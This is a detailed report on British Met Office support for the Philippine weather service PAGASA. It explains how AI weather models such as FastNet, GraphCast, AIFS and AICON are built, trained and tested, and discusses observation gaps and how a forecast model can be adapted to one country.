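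The larger job was to bring the Met Office's Unified Model, the physics-based system it uses for all its own forecasts, to Manila. Development began in June 2014, installation began in February 2016, and a Cray supercomputer followed in 2017. Met Office staff also ran the model for the Manila area on a grid with points 2 kilometres apart, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms. They trained PAGASA's forecasters in Britain and taught some of them to train others.

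Typhoon Hagupit tested the relationship in December 2014. The Met Office's global model picked up the storm four days before landfall, but the world's leading models gave different paths for it. The storm could move slowly along a northern track or faster along a southern one, putting different places in danger at different times. The Met Office ran extra high-resolution ensembles to estimate how likely each track was and passed the results to PAGASA, which used them alongside other data in its warnings. Hagupit came ashore on 6 December and passed south of Manila.

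Julian Menadue, who managed the partnership for the Met Office, said that better warnings had saved many lives. This may well be true, but he was judging his own organisation's work, and the case study doesn't estimate how many people would have died without the help. An earlier Met Office account, *Enhanced preparedness and response in the Philippines*, also claims that the project helped save lives, but gives other reasons for the lower death toll. The authorities remembered Haiyan and evacuated huge numbers of people, and Hagupit peaked three days before it reached land. The same account describes the forecast for Hagupit as far less certain than the one for Haiyan, yet Haiyan killed many more people, so death tolls are a poor measure of a forecaster's skill.

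Vicente Malano, then PAGASA's acting administrator, was more specific in his thanks to the Met Office, writing that its guidance had helped PAGASA understand how Hagupit was behaving, compare the different models and check its own forecast. His account is easier for an outsider to believe because it describes what forecasters did with the help.

The 2017 case study also reports a measured improvement in forecasts of a cyclone's track, which had once stayed within 100 kilometres up to about 24 hours ahead and now did so up to about 36 hours ahead. Twelve more hours is a lot of extra time to evacuate a coastal town. The Met Office attributes the gain to a 10 per cent improvement in accuracy at landfall, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. If errors grow steadily with lead time, cutting them by 10 per cent adds only about three hours. Other changes probably contributed, and the case study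 does not give the number of storms behind either figure.

The research agreement of July 2017 was meant to continue this work for three years. A UK government press release that month listed Britain's planned contribution as an "indicative" £2 million, and the Philippines was to match it. The scientists aimed to improve fine-scale models of severe weather and how forecasters turn the models' output into advice. The equal contribution is encouraging after WISER's troubles with running costs, because a service that pays for half of a project has more reason to keep using the results.

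### The AI systems already in the country

PAGASA and its neighbours in government had plenty of AI help before the British offer, and more arrived soon afterwards.

| System | Who runs or supplies it | Main dates | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-4RP, also called GaBAI | PAGASA and a DOST technology institute, with the US company Atmo | Agreement 2023, first system 2024, data sharing February 2025 | Detailed local weather forecasts |
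| Flood system for the Laoag River | PAGASA | Adopted 2023 | Floods in one river basin |
| AI-TEWS | PAGASA | Described as a current project | Behaviour of tropical cyclones |
| Weathernews service, with Google models | Weathernews, a Japanese company | Agreement November 2025 | Typhoons, heavy rain and floods |
| GATES | DOST, with Japan's aid agency | Japanese support announced June 2026 | Joining up maps, climate data and hazard data |
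| Project NOAH | University of the Philippines | Began 2012, 1 billion pesos in August 2026 | Floods and other hazards |

GovInsider gives GaBAI as another name for AI-4RP, which DOST-ASTI (2025) describes as a collaboration with Atmo, so it is not a purely Philippine rival to Atmo's system. Under the data-sharing agreement of 18 February 2025, Atmo receives historical measurements from PAGASA, and its system will also take in readings from other government weather stations. In return, Atmo's staff have trained Filipino scientists to prepare data and analyse how well the model performs. DOST-ASTI does not say who will own the trained network when the project ends, which matters because the Philippine side supplies the measurements and Atmo supplies the code.

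Servando's account in GovInsider most clearly describes what PAGASA hopes AI will improve. AI-4RP and a related project on water supplies have been testing whether an AI model could narrow the spacing between grid points from 3 kilometres to 2, extend the forecast from two days to 14, and cut the time for a run from three hours to 15 minutes. The starting figures are probably those of the physics-based model PAGASA uses for detailed forecasts, so a British model would probably have to improve on them. None of these figures measures accuracy. A 14-day rain forecast may be no more accurate than the historical average for those dates, and a model with a finer grid can still put a thunderstorm in the wrong place.

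The agreement with Weathernews dates from 4 November 2025, though the company had worked with PAGASA since 2015. In *Accelerating collaboration with public institutions around the world*, Weathernews promises its own AI forecasts of typhoons and rain together with Google's models for cyclones and floods, as well as talks on sharing techniques and developing staff. Google's account of the arrangement, published in the Manila Bulletin as *Google's AI models are helping forecast extreme weather in the Philippines* (2025), calls its technology among the best in the world but gives no results for Philippine storms.

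Japan's part in GATES became public three days before the British launch. *DOST partners with Japan agency for AI disaster analytics* (Sagcal, 2026) describes the programme as a three-year effort to combine data from several agencies, including PAGASA. It could help officials find the schools and hospitals in the path of a flood, but it isn't a weather model, so the forecast would have to come from elsewhere.

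In August 2026 the Philippine government released 1 billion pesos, about $16.4 million, to the University of the Philippines for a separate project, Project NOAH, as Xinhua's *Philippine government boosts AI flood forecasting with 1-bln-peso funding* (2026) reported. That is nearly eight times the 130 million pesos Britain planned to contribute in 2017. The grant will pay for AI-assisted flood models, live hazard monitoring and LiDAR, which maps the ground with lasers, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DBM releases P1 billion for AI-powered flood forecasting under Project NOAH* (2026). Such flood models need rainfall forecasts, so better ones from PAGASA would make the university's work more useful.

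None of these announcements includes a test that an outsider could use to choose between the systems. DOST-ASTI came closest in March 2025, when it said that PAGASA's project team was comparing Atmo's models with the physics-based models in use, but it gave no results.

### What another partner could add

PAGASA's long-term goal is a homegrown AI forecasting system, its deputy administrator for research, Marcelino Villafuerte, said at a meeting recorded in the Philippine Consulate General in San Francisco's *Consul General Ferrer Meets with DOST-PAGASA Officials*. Servando told GovInsider that AI requires plenty of good data, powerful computers and continuing training, and that local governments and emergency responders had not yet been trained.

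If the Met Office takes the homegrown goal seriously, it should give PAGASA the code and training data along with the trained model, and help PAGASA's scientists adapt the model themselves. This approach worked for WISER in Pakistan. A company that sells forecasts has less reason to offer this help, since it would be training its customer to do without it.

Testing is another gap. The Met Office knows the Unified Model better than anyone, and could help PAGASA compare it with Atmo's and Google's models on the same storms, using the same rain gauges. The Met Office would have a conflict of interest if its own AI model were also being tested. PAGASA could reduce that problem by choosing the storms, measurements and scoring methods before anyone sees the results, and by publishing the results whichever model does best.

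Without such a comparison, another model could make a forecaster's job harder. When good models disagree about a typhoon, as they did over Hagupit, an extra forecast is useful only if PAGASA knows how often its source has been right before. Agreement between models can also mislead, because most AI models learn from the same reconstructions of past weather and may share the same mistakes. The danger is greater if suppliers' forecasts reach mayors directly, because a mayor who sees a milder forecast on a company's website may delay an evacuation that PAGASA has advised.

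Every partner also takes up staff time with its own workshops, data formats and reports. PAGASA needs people for this work who understand both Philippine weather and neural networks, and there are unlikely to be many. They may also be needed in the forecast room during a typhoon. The UK could reduce the burden by working with AI-4RP's existing team and using its methods of checking forecasts, although a separate British project would be easier to publicise.

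As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that work under the new partnership had started in Manila. The most recent joint activity on record was before the launch, on 14 March 2026, when a Met Office scientist, a British university researcher and two PAGASA weather specialists visited IESM, the University of the Philippines' meteorology institute, to discuss models for predicting coastal hazards in Southeast Asia. The visit was part of the older research programme, which has run in the region since 2016. Coastal hazards would also be a good subject for the new partnership. The AI announcements in the Philippines mostly cover typhoons, rain and river floods, with much less on storm surge, and predicting surge requires both accurate wind forecasts and a good model of the sea.

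## How an AI weather model is built: the Met Office's FastNet

FastNet is an AI weather model that the Met Office has been developing since 2023 with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It is named after a sea area in the Shipping Forecast. The Foreign Office and Met Office partnership may end up supplying another organisation's model, but FastNet is the best guide to what the Met Office can build because its developers have published the design, the training method and the test results, including several unfavourable ones.

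### One six-hour step

FastNet starts from the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six hours later. Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*. Their main version covers the globe with a grid of points about one degree, or 104 kilometres, apart. Each point has 85 numbers. Sixty-five describe the wind, temperature, moisture and pressure pattern at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and seven describe conditions at the surface. The other 13 don't need to be forecast, such as the height of the land, the time of year and the strength of the sunlight. This version cannot forecast rain because the 85 numbers do not include rainfall.

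The network does most of its computation on a coarser set of points, called the mesh. To build it, the developers start with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and split every triangle into four, five times over. This gives 10,242 points, or nodes, spread almost evenly around the globe. Each grid point's 85 numbers go to the two nearest nodes, where a small neural network converts them into 768 new ones. These have no fixed physical meaning, and training determines what they represent.

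The model then runs sixteen rounds of "message passing". In each round, a small network calculates a message for every link between two nodes, using the sender's 768 numbers and the link's length and direction. Each node then combines the messages it receives and updates its own numbers. The mesh keeps the links from every stage of the splitting, so some join close neighbours and others span thousands of kilometres. With only the shortest links, which are about 280 kilometres long, information could travel at most about 4,500 kilometres in sixteen rounds. The long links let conditions over the Indian Ocean affect the forecast for the Pacific within a single step.

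Finally, each grid point collects the results from its three nearest nodes, and another small network turns them into a predicted change in each of the 72 weather variables. FastNet adds these changes to the state it started from. Predicting the change works better than predicting the whole state, since much of the atmosphere looks similar six hours later. The new state then becomes the input for the next step, so any error in an early step carries into all the later ones. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

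### Training and the 2022 test

FastNet was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.1 in *FastNet*. They trained it on four snapshots a day from 1980 to 2020, about 60,000 in all, and kept 2021 for checks during development and 2022 for the final test.

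Training has two phases, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, the network predicts a single six-hour step, and a program compares the result with ERA5 and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. The developers of version 1.0 went through the whole archive 100 times. They then fine-tuned the network by running it for several steps on its own output and scoring the whole sequence. Fine-tuning made forecasts several days ahead more accurate and the six-hour forecast slightly less so. Daub and colleagues tried sequences of up to twelve steps but settled on seven, about two days, because longer ones made the forecasts blurrier without making them more accurate.

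In the 2022 test, Daub and colleagues compared FastNet with the Met Office's Global Model, the worldwide version of its physics-based system, at lead times from 12 hours to seven days. FastNet had smaller errors for nearly every variable and lead time. The exception was the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, which steers many storms and which the Global Model predicted better for the first four days. FastNet also did better in the tropics on the two variables reported by region, sea-level pressure and the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up. That is encouraging for the Philippines, though neither variable measures how hard it will rain.

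FastNet had one advantage in the comparison. It started from ERA5, which can include measurements that arrived too late for a live forecast, while the Global Model started from the Met Office's live estimate of the atmosphere. The researchers scored each model against the same data source it started from. They also averaged both models' output onto a grid of 1.5 degrees, about 165 kilometres, which is too coarse to show the core of a typhoon. Daub and colleagues wrote that FastNet needed more tests from live starting conditions before anyone could use it with confidence. The Met Office has since been running it from live conditions every day and publishing a sample of the output.

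### Why the forecasts blur

The developers trained version 1.0 to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. This is the usual choice, but it can favour a forecast that spreads rain out over a sharp one that puts it slightly in the wrong place. Suppose that 10 millimetres of rain fall in one of ten grid boxes and the other nine stay dry. A forecast of 10 millimetres in a neighbouring box is wrong by 10 in two boxes, so its mean squared error is (100 + 100) ÷ 10 = 20. A forecast of no rain anywhere is wrong in only one box, and its error is 10. A forecast of 5 millimetres in each of the two boxes has an error of (25 + 25) ÷ 10 = 5.

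So the forecast with the right storm in slightly the wrong place comes last, behind a forecast with no storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the score counts both the rain forecast where none fell and the rain that fell where none was forecast. If the storm is equally likely to hit either box, a model that picks one will score 0 half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 10, while a model that always puts 5 millimetres in both will score 5 every time. In general, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes.

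The average of many possible typhoons is a broad, weak typhoon. If a drain overflows at 8 millimetres, a forecast of 5 in both boxes gives no sign of the flood, even though it has the best score of the three. Blurring increases with lead time because there are more possible outcomes to average. An AI model can therefore have a lower mean squared error than a physics-based model and still be worse for issuing warnings.

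### Three changes in FastNet 1.1

Dunstan and colleagues kept the network's basic design for version 1.1 and changed the loss function, the formula that scores forecasts during training. Their main change adapts a formula by Christopher Subich and colleagues. It first splits each weather map into waves of different sizes, much as an audio engineer splits a sound into bass and treble. The loss for a map is then

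Σₖ [ (√Fₖ − √Tₖ)² + 2 · max(Fₖ, Tₖ) · (1 − Cₖ) ]

k labels the size of the waves, and a higher k means smaller waves. Fₖ is the strength, or power, of the forecast's waves of that size, and Tₖ is the power of the true waves. Cₖ is the coherence, which is 1 if the forecast's waves line up perfectly with the true waves and 0 if they are unrelated. The first term penalises waves that are too weak or too strong, and the second penalises waves in the wrong place.

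Ordinary squared error fits the same formula, except that it has √(FₖTₖ) in place of the larger of Fₖ and Tₖ. Using the larger value removes the advantage of blurring. Suppose a model can achieve a coherence of only 0.5 for small features three days ahead. Under ordinary squared error, it scores best by making those features half as strong as the real ones, because a weak wave in the wrong place incurs a smaller penalty than a strong one. Under the new formula, weakening the waves does not reduce the penalty for misplacing them, so the model scores best by keeping them at full strength.

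Dunstan and colleagues applied the new loss in an extra round of fine-tuning. Typical errors rose by only a few per cent, and the forecasts kept much more of their fine detail. The clearest example was Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in September 2022. The version trained on squared error alone made the storm too smooth and its winds far too weak. The new loss restored much of the storm's structure and gave more accurate peak winds from about five days ahead. Both versions predicted too high a pressure at the storm's centre, probably because the grid was too coarse.

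A different fault showed up around Storm Ciarán, which struck north-west Europe in November 2023. When the researchers calculated winds from FastNet's pressure field, they found a honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal mesh rather than the weather. They removed it by adding gradients (differences between neighbouring points) to the loss. This took hardly any extra computing, but on its own it made typical errors larger, and at long lead times the storm's centre was well west of its true position.

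The last change was to how wind forecasts are scored. Weather models usually store wind as an eastward and a northward speed, and scoring forecasts by the squared error in those two numbers favours winds that are too slow. For example, if a forecast gets the direction of a 20-metre-per-second wind wrong by 60 degrees, it scores best by giving a speed of 10 metres per second. Dunstan and colleagues therefore scored speed and direction separately and gave speed five times the weight. The forecasts became less biased towards slow winds, though they still underestimated the very strongest. In six-hour forecasts of strong winds, the direction became slightly less accurate, which is a sensible trade-off if the aim is to predict damage to buildings.

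With all three changes, FastNet 1.1 still had smaller errors than the Global Model for most variables and lead times up to seven days. The Met Office's summary, *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, is a little more modest, describing FastNet's accuracy as comparable to the Global Model's and better on some measures. Dunstan and colleagues call the work a proof of principle and had not looked for the best settings. Much of their evidence on extremes comes from two Atlantic storms, and version 1.1 still does not forecast rainfall.

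### A 1.5-kilometre grid over the UK

In October 2026 the team published *Scale-Aware and Spatially-Localised Optimisation of Kilometre-Scale MLWP Models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026), which tests a much finer, experimental version of FastNet. This version does predict rain, and it forecasts the whole world on a 31-kilometre grid and the UK on a 1.5-kilometre grid at the same time. Both grids share one internal mesh, whose points are about 110 kilometres apart over most of the globe and 4 kilometres apart over the UK.

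The researchers trained the model on ERA5 for global weather and on the Met Office's own high-resolution analyses from 2020 to 2022 for British weather. The UK covers so little of the globe that it would have contributed less than 1 per cent of the training loss, so they raised its share to 33 per cent. Few weather services have a comparable archive of high-resolution analyses for their own country, and those without one would need to create it or find another way to adapt the model.

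Chappell and colleagues looked for a loss that keeps small features sharp without moving them to the wrong place. The waves in the FastNet 1.1 formula stretch across the whole map, so a correction meant for a shower over Wales can also alter the forecast for Kent. They replaced these waves with wavelets, short ripples that each cover a small area, and applied the same two penalties, for strength and for position, to wavelets of several sizes in six directions. They trained three versions of the model, one with squared error, one with ordinary waves over the UK and one with wavelets, and ran each four times a day through 2023.

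The researchers checked the surface forecasts against measurements from 114 British weather stations. When they compared each station with the forecast for a single point, the version trained on squared error was usually slightly more accurate, especially for rain. To allow for small errors of position, they also compared each station with all the forecast values in a square around it, between 4.5 and 16.5 kilometres wide. They scored this second comparison with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a range of forecast values and the observed value. The wavelet version generally scored better, most clearly for wind. It also produced more realistic amounts of heavy rain, though all three versions underestimated the heaviest rain.

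For a warning service, I'd-rather-be-nearly-right accuracy of this kind is usually worth more than a slightly better score at each point.

A mayor can act on a forecast that places a violent downpour five kilometres from where it falls, but not on a forecast of drizzle across the whole province. However, the result comes from one country with a mild climate, and Chappell and colleagues want tests in other regions and kinds of weather.

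### Ensembles without blurring

All these versions of FastNet produce a single forecast with no measure of its uncertainty, and a better loss function doesn't change that. To estimate the uncertainty, a weather service can run FastNet many times from slightly different starting conditions, as it would a physics-based model. Other developers have built the uncertainty into the network itself.

GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), uses diffusion, the method behind many AI image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise to real weather maps, and the network learns to remove it. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and removes it over many passes, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, until it has a plausible map for 12 hours later. Different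 starting noise gives a different map, so repeating the process produces an ensemble. Each member is a sharp map of possible weather rather than an average. The many passes make GenCast slower than a model that needs only one.

FGN, from Ferran Alet and colleagues at the same company, needs one pass through the network per step. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), they feed 32 random numbers into the network at each step, and training determines how those numbers alter the forecast. They also train several copies of the network, and the differences between the copies' forecasts show some of the uncertainty in the model itself. Because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, the network cannot vary the forecast for each place independently, which helps keep each member's weather consistent across places.

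FGN is trained on CRPS, which for one place is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower scores are better. In the ten-box example, suppose half the members put 10 millimetres in the correct box and half put it next door. In the correct box, the members are wrong by 5 on average, and two members picked at random also differ by 5 on average, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A blurred forecast of 5 millimetres from every member scores 5. A sharp but varied ensemble therefore scores better than a blurred one, and Dunstan and colleagues acknowledge that several studies have effectively removed blurring by training on probabilities. For a forecaster who has to say how likely a flood is, training on probabilities is probably better than sharpening a single forecast.

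### GraphCast, AIFS and AICON

FastNet's design draws most on GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Both use a mesh with short and long links, 16 rounds of message passing, and fine-tuning over longer and longer sequences. GraphCast uses a finer grid, and Daub and colleagues found that FastNet version 1.0 did not match GraphCast's accuracy.

| Model | Developer | Grid spacing | Time step | Learned from | Status in late 2026 |
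|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastNet 1.1 | Met Office and Alan Turing Institute | 104 km | 6 hours | ERA5 | Research |
| FastNet UK experiment | Met Office and Alan Turing Institute | 31 km, with 1.5 km over the UK | 6 hours | ERA5 and Met Office UK analyses | Research |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | About 28 km | 6 hours | ERA5 | Published 2023 |
| AIFS | ECMWF | About 31 km | 6 hours | ERA5 and recent ECMWF analyses | Operational since February 2025 |
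| AICON | Deutscher Wetterdienst | 13 km | 3 hours | ICON-DREAM, a German reanalysis | Operational since March 2026 |

AIFS is ECMWF's own AI model. Its early versions passed messages much as GraphCast does. Later versions use attention, in which the network learns how much weight to give each piece of information from elsewhere. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, with gains of up to 20 per cent. ECMWF began using it daily alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025.

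Germany's national weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, took a different approach to blurring in its AICON model. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, describe a test on a coarse version of the model. Fine-tuning it on 24-hour forecasts gave it smaller errors than the German physics-based model for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it lost detail in features smaller than about 1,000 kilometres. To keep this detail, they trained the full model only on single three-hour steps.

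The results show the drawbacks of that decision. In a year of checks against measurements, AICON was more accurate than the physics-based model for most surface variables in the first few days of a forecast, but less accurate for surface pressure after about day two. Its maps were still smoother than the physics-based ones, and it underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026. After about three days, it also began to produce unrealistically heavy rain at single grid points along coasts, which would be a serious problem in a country of 7,000 islands.

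Before relying on AICON, the German service ran it continuously for six months while its forecasters compared it with other models almost every day. They judged it about as good as the physics-based model for the weather they cared about most, but found that it tended to underestimate extremes. AICON's successive forecasts for the same day also swung back and forth less often, which makes it easier to decide when to issue a warning. PAGASA could run a similar trial of whichever model it receives.

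AIFS, AICON and the UK version of FastNet all use Anemoi, a free software framework that ECMWF and European weather services develop together. Dunstan and colleagues argue that the network's design may matter less than the training data, the loss function and efficient computing. If so, a Filipino scientist who learned to prepare data and train a model in Anemoi could apply that skill to a British, German or European model, even after the partnership ended.

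### What the computing costs

The government's claim that AI forecasting is faster and cheaper is well supported for running a trained model. ECMWF says that making a forecast with AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy its physics-based model needs, and that a full 15-day forecast takes minutes on its supercomputer. The Met Office says only that AI models take a fraction of the time.

Training takes far longer, but it is not prohibitively expensive. Daub and colleagues pre-trained the one-degree FastNet in two and a quarter days on eight A100 chips, a type of processor common in AI work, for a total of 432 chip-hours. Fine-tuning took another 76 hours, or about 600 chip-hours if they used the same eight chips. A version on a 31-kilometre grid needed about 4,400 chip-hours in all. Training AICON took about 2,900 chip-hours, and training the UK version of FastNet took about 2,500 on newer,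 faster chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the largest of these totals would cost about $13,000.

These figures cover only the runs that the developers list, and leave out staff, failed experiments and the decades of measurements and physics-based modelling behind ERA5. They also exclude the physics-based forecasting that supplies each day's starting conditions. AICON starts from the German model's analysis, and the FastNet trial starts from the Met Office's. ECMWF is testing a model that starts directly from measurements, described in its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). For now, though, a weather service that switches to AI depends on a supercomputer, whether its own or another organisation's.

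For a country like the Philippines, the Met Office or ECMWF could supply the starting conditions. PAGASA would then need a modest computer, a reliable internet connection and a guarantee that the starting conditions will keep arriving. The guarantee may be the hardest to get, since it has to last longer than a typical aid programme. Each forecast costs less, but a service that keeps its physics-based model running as a check will at first spend more in total.

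### What the Met Office itself uses

There is no public evidence that the Met Office uses any AI weather model in its operational forecasts. In late November 2026 its page *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* still described FastNet as a "non-operational trial" and told readers not to use the output "commercially or as a decision-making aid". The page named no AI model in operational use. The Met Office has long planned to combine AI and physics-based models, and its *On the path to delivering next generation UK weather forecasts* gives the project's ultimate goal as making FastNet operational as part of such a blend.

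TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) reports that the Met Office uses machine learning. But a weather service can use machine learning to spot faulty measurements or correct a physics-based forecast without having a neural network predict the weather. In a survey reported in the same article, 11 per cent of people were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, against 30 per cent for established methods, so the Met Office has some reason to be careful with its own public.

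This caution is defensible but awkward for the partnership. Germany's weather service and ECMWF already rely on AI models every day, but the Met Office does not yet, even though the UK is offering to help other countries do so. If the Met Office supplied FastNet now, PAGASA would receive a model that the Met Office tells people in Britain not to base decisions on. The Met Office could instead help PAGASA run AIFS or another established model. Norway's weather service and ECMWF did something similar in 2025, when they built a customised AI model with Malawi's forecasters, as MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* reports.

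### The AWAKEN project

The best evidence of a link between FastNet and the Foreign Office is in the acknowledgements of the October 2026 paper. Chappell and colleagues write that the Alan Turing Institute and a Met Office project called AWAKEN fund FastNet's development. AWAKEN's money comes through the International Science Partnerships Fund, a government fund that also supports the Met Office's research with the Philippines and its neighbours. AWAKEN also has "support" from the Foreign Office and the UK's department for business and science.

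Searches up to early December 2026 found no public statement of AWAKEN's aims, budget, dates or partner countries. In April 2026, the Met Office page on the fund listed three main programmes but not AWAKEN, which may have started later or been too small to list. It is unclear from the acknowledgement whether FCDO's support was money, advice or introductions abroad.

The fund exists to pay for science with other countries, so AWAKEN probably concerns more than British weather. The Met Office may intend to adapt the UK version of FastNet for partners overseas, which the FCDO connection makes more plausible. This is still a guess, and the only fine-grid results so far are for the UK. A published list of AWAKEN's aims and partners would show whether FCDO is already helping to pay for the model it plans to share.

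## Fitting a model to one country

Every global AI model produces a forecast for Ghana, Malawi and the Philippines, but local forecasters may find it hard to use. On a 31-kilometre grid, such as the one ECMWF's AIFS uses, a single value can cover a whole city and the hills behind it. The model will also have learned any errors in its training data, which are likely to be larger where there are few weather stations. A weather service can deal with these faults in several ways, from a simple statistical correction to a new model of its own, but all of them require measurements.

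### Starting conditions

Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, approximate the error after t days as

E(t) ≈ E(0) · e^(λt)

E(0) is the starting error and λ is its growth rate. The error roughly doubles each day, so λ is about 0.7 per day. Halving the starting error therefore gains about a day, making a three-day forecast as accurate as a two-day forecast was before. A poor model makes the error grow faster, but even a perfect model could not remove the starting error.

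Only a few large centres, including ECMWF, the Met Office and the US agency NOAA, produce global starting conditions. At ECMWF, this work takes about 40 per cent of the computing for daily forecasts. Producing the starting conditions for its ensemble alone occupies about 1,800 computer nodes for an hour.

AI can now do much of this work too. Gupta and colleagues, a team from the chipmaker Nvidia, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE, trained a network called HealDA to turn a day's measurements into starting conditions in under a second on one chip. They used its output to start several existing AI models, whose forecasts lost less than a day of lead time compared with forecasts started from ERA5. HealDA was weakest high in the atmosphere, where its errors for the pressure pattern about five kilometres up were about twice those of ECMWF's own starting conditions. It doesn't need a supercomputer,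 but it still needs the instruments that supply about 10 million readings for each estimate.

### Missing stations and the fund to pay for them

WMO, the UN's weather body, sets the basic surface and balloon measurements that each country must make and share, under a standard called the Global Basic Observing Network. The balloons measure the atmosphere above the reach of ground stations. The standard has been mandatory since 2023, but few poor countries can meet it. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9 per cent of the required surface stations and 13 per cent of the balloon stations report as they should, according to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Across 39 countries affected by conflict or weak government, only seven surface stations in total do so.

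Most of the least developed countries are African, though WMO's figures do not directly compare Africa with Europe. Adding a balloon over an empty part of the Pacific affects forecasts far more than adding one over Europe, where the network is so dense that one more makes little difference.

The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) is the UN fund set up to close these gaps. It opened in July 2022 and gives grants that cover running costs as well as equipment, which WISER's projects often lacked. By April 2026, twelve funders had pledged $152.5 million, and SOFF had approved $126 million of investment in 23 countries. Spending has been much slower, reaching $42.2 million by the end of 2025 according to the UN MPTF Office (2026), which administers the money.

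Progress so far has been small. The number of stations in Rwanda that meet the standard has risen from one to four. Two stations in Cabo Verde have shared their readings internationally since June 2026, according to Inforpress' *Two weather stations in Cabo Verde are now transmitting real-time data* (2026). Many of the delays have little to do with meteorology. Crews in the Solomon Islands had to clear unexploded Second World War munitions before they could build, and in Mozambique a 15-metre building shaded a planned site. In July 2026, WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) reported that nearly 90 per cent of required measurements were still missing across 77 countries, though that figure may come from the original baseline and leave out the newest stations.

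SOFF says it needs another $150 million by 2027. Repnik (2026), in *Innovating ways to support developing countries*, expected SOFF to launch a bond at COP31, the UN climate summit in November 2026, so that it could spend donors' long-term pledges sooner. Negotiators at the summit called on governments to support observing networks, which does not commit them to provide money. The United States owes WMO more than $36 million in dues for 2025 and 2026, according to Pardikar (2026) in *One Glimmer of Hope from COP31*.

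The UK advises Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Cambodia, the Marshall Islands and Zambia as part of SOFF, but does not appear among the fund's twelve funders. This is surprising for a government that wants to lead the world in AI forecasting, since a contribution would improve the data that every model uses. The Philippines is neither a least developed country nor a small island state, so it falls outside SOFF's current priority group and would need other funding for new stations.

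### Experiments with fewer and more measurements

ECMWF added simulated stations to its forecasting system to test what SOFF's stations might achieve. ECMWF's *Impact experiments support initiative for more weather observations* describes eight scenarios with different combinations of surface, balloon and marine measurements. The extra readings made the starting conditions less uncertain, most of all where the new stations were densest. According to SOFF's summary, such stations could cut forecast errors by more than 30 per cent in Africa and by up to 20 per cent in the Pacific islands. These figures are probably optimistic for a real network, because the simulated stations had no power failures or year-long waits for spare parts.

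An experiment with real balloons was less encouraging. In June and July 2016, scientists launched about 900 balloons from 12 stations in southern West Africa, then reran ECMWF's forecasts without the data. *The influence of DACCIWA radiosonde data on the quality of ECMWF analyses* reports that the balloon data improved estimates of wind but hardly reduced the model's tendency to make the lower atmosphere too cold and dry. The benefit to forecasts faded within about a day. The researchers blamed the model and the way it takes in data more than the shortage of measurements, which supports trying a different kind of model in the region.

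AI models seem to lose little accuracy when some stations drop out, at least in rich countries. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports almost no change in an AI system's errors when a random 30 per cent of stations were withheld. Withholding half made forecasts for the next 18 hours only modestly worse, and the system still outperformed HRRR, NOAA's detailed physics-based model for the United States. But a dense network that loses a random half of its stations still has one near most places, while a country that loses two of its four stations could have whole provinces without one.

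Satellites fill part of the gap. According to ECMWF's *The importance of additional surface-based observations in data-sparse regions*, they supplied about 74 per cent of the total measured benefit of observations in 2019, although an isolated ground station was worth much more than one in a region with many stations. A weather service with few stations can get a reasonable forecast of large weather systems from global data. It needs its own gauges mainly for local detail and to check past forecasts.

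### Five ways to adapt a forecast

The table lists the choices from least to most demanding. Few projects publish their staffing, so the staff and time figures are rough estimates.

| Option | Data | Computing | Staff and time | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use another centre's maps | None for training | Office computer and internet | Existing forecasters, weeks | Nobody local can fix the model's faults |
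| Correct the maps by post-processing | Several years of old forecasts and matching measurements | Desktop computer | One or two people, months | The correction goes out of date |
| Fine-tune a global model | Months to years of local data | A few AI chips for days or weeks | Small machine-learning team, about a year | The model learns the quirks of a few stations |
| Train a regional model | Several years of detailed local analyses | Hundreds to thousands of chip-hours | Larger team, one to three years | There may be no archive to learn from |
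| Predict directly from measurements | Long satellite and station records, plus live feeds | A few chips to run, more to train | Research team, several years | Forecasts are still coarse and may lack rain |

Using another centre's maps is cheap and quick. ECMWF's *Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) dedicated dataset* describes a set of real-time forecasts that ECMWF is gradually giving to weather services in 76 countries. Forecasters can look at the forecasts the day they arrive, but have to learn their faults by experience and allow for them by hand.

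Post-processing makes those allowances automatically. The simplest version replaces each forecast x with a·x + b, and a computer calculates a and b for each station from past forecasts and measurements. If a model has always been 2°C too cold in one town, a is 1 and b is 2. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) applied this correction to ECMWF's forecasts and found that it helped most in West Africa and the Pacific. For three years, national weather services in East Africa have used a more elaborate method, a neural network, for rainfall. It runs on a standard desktop computer without a graphics chip, according to *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025).

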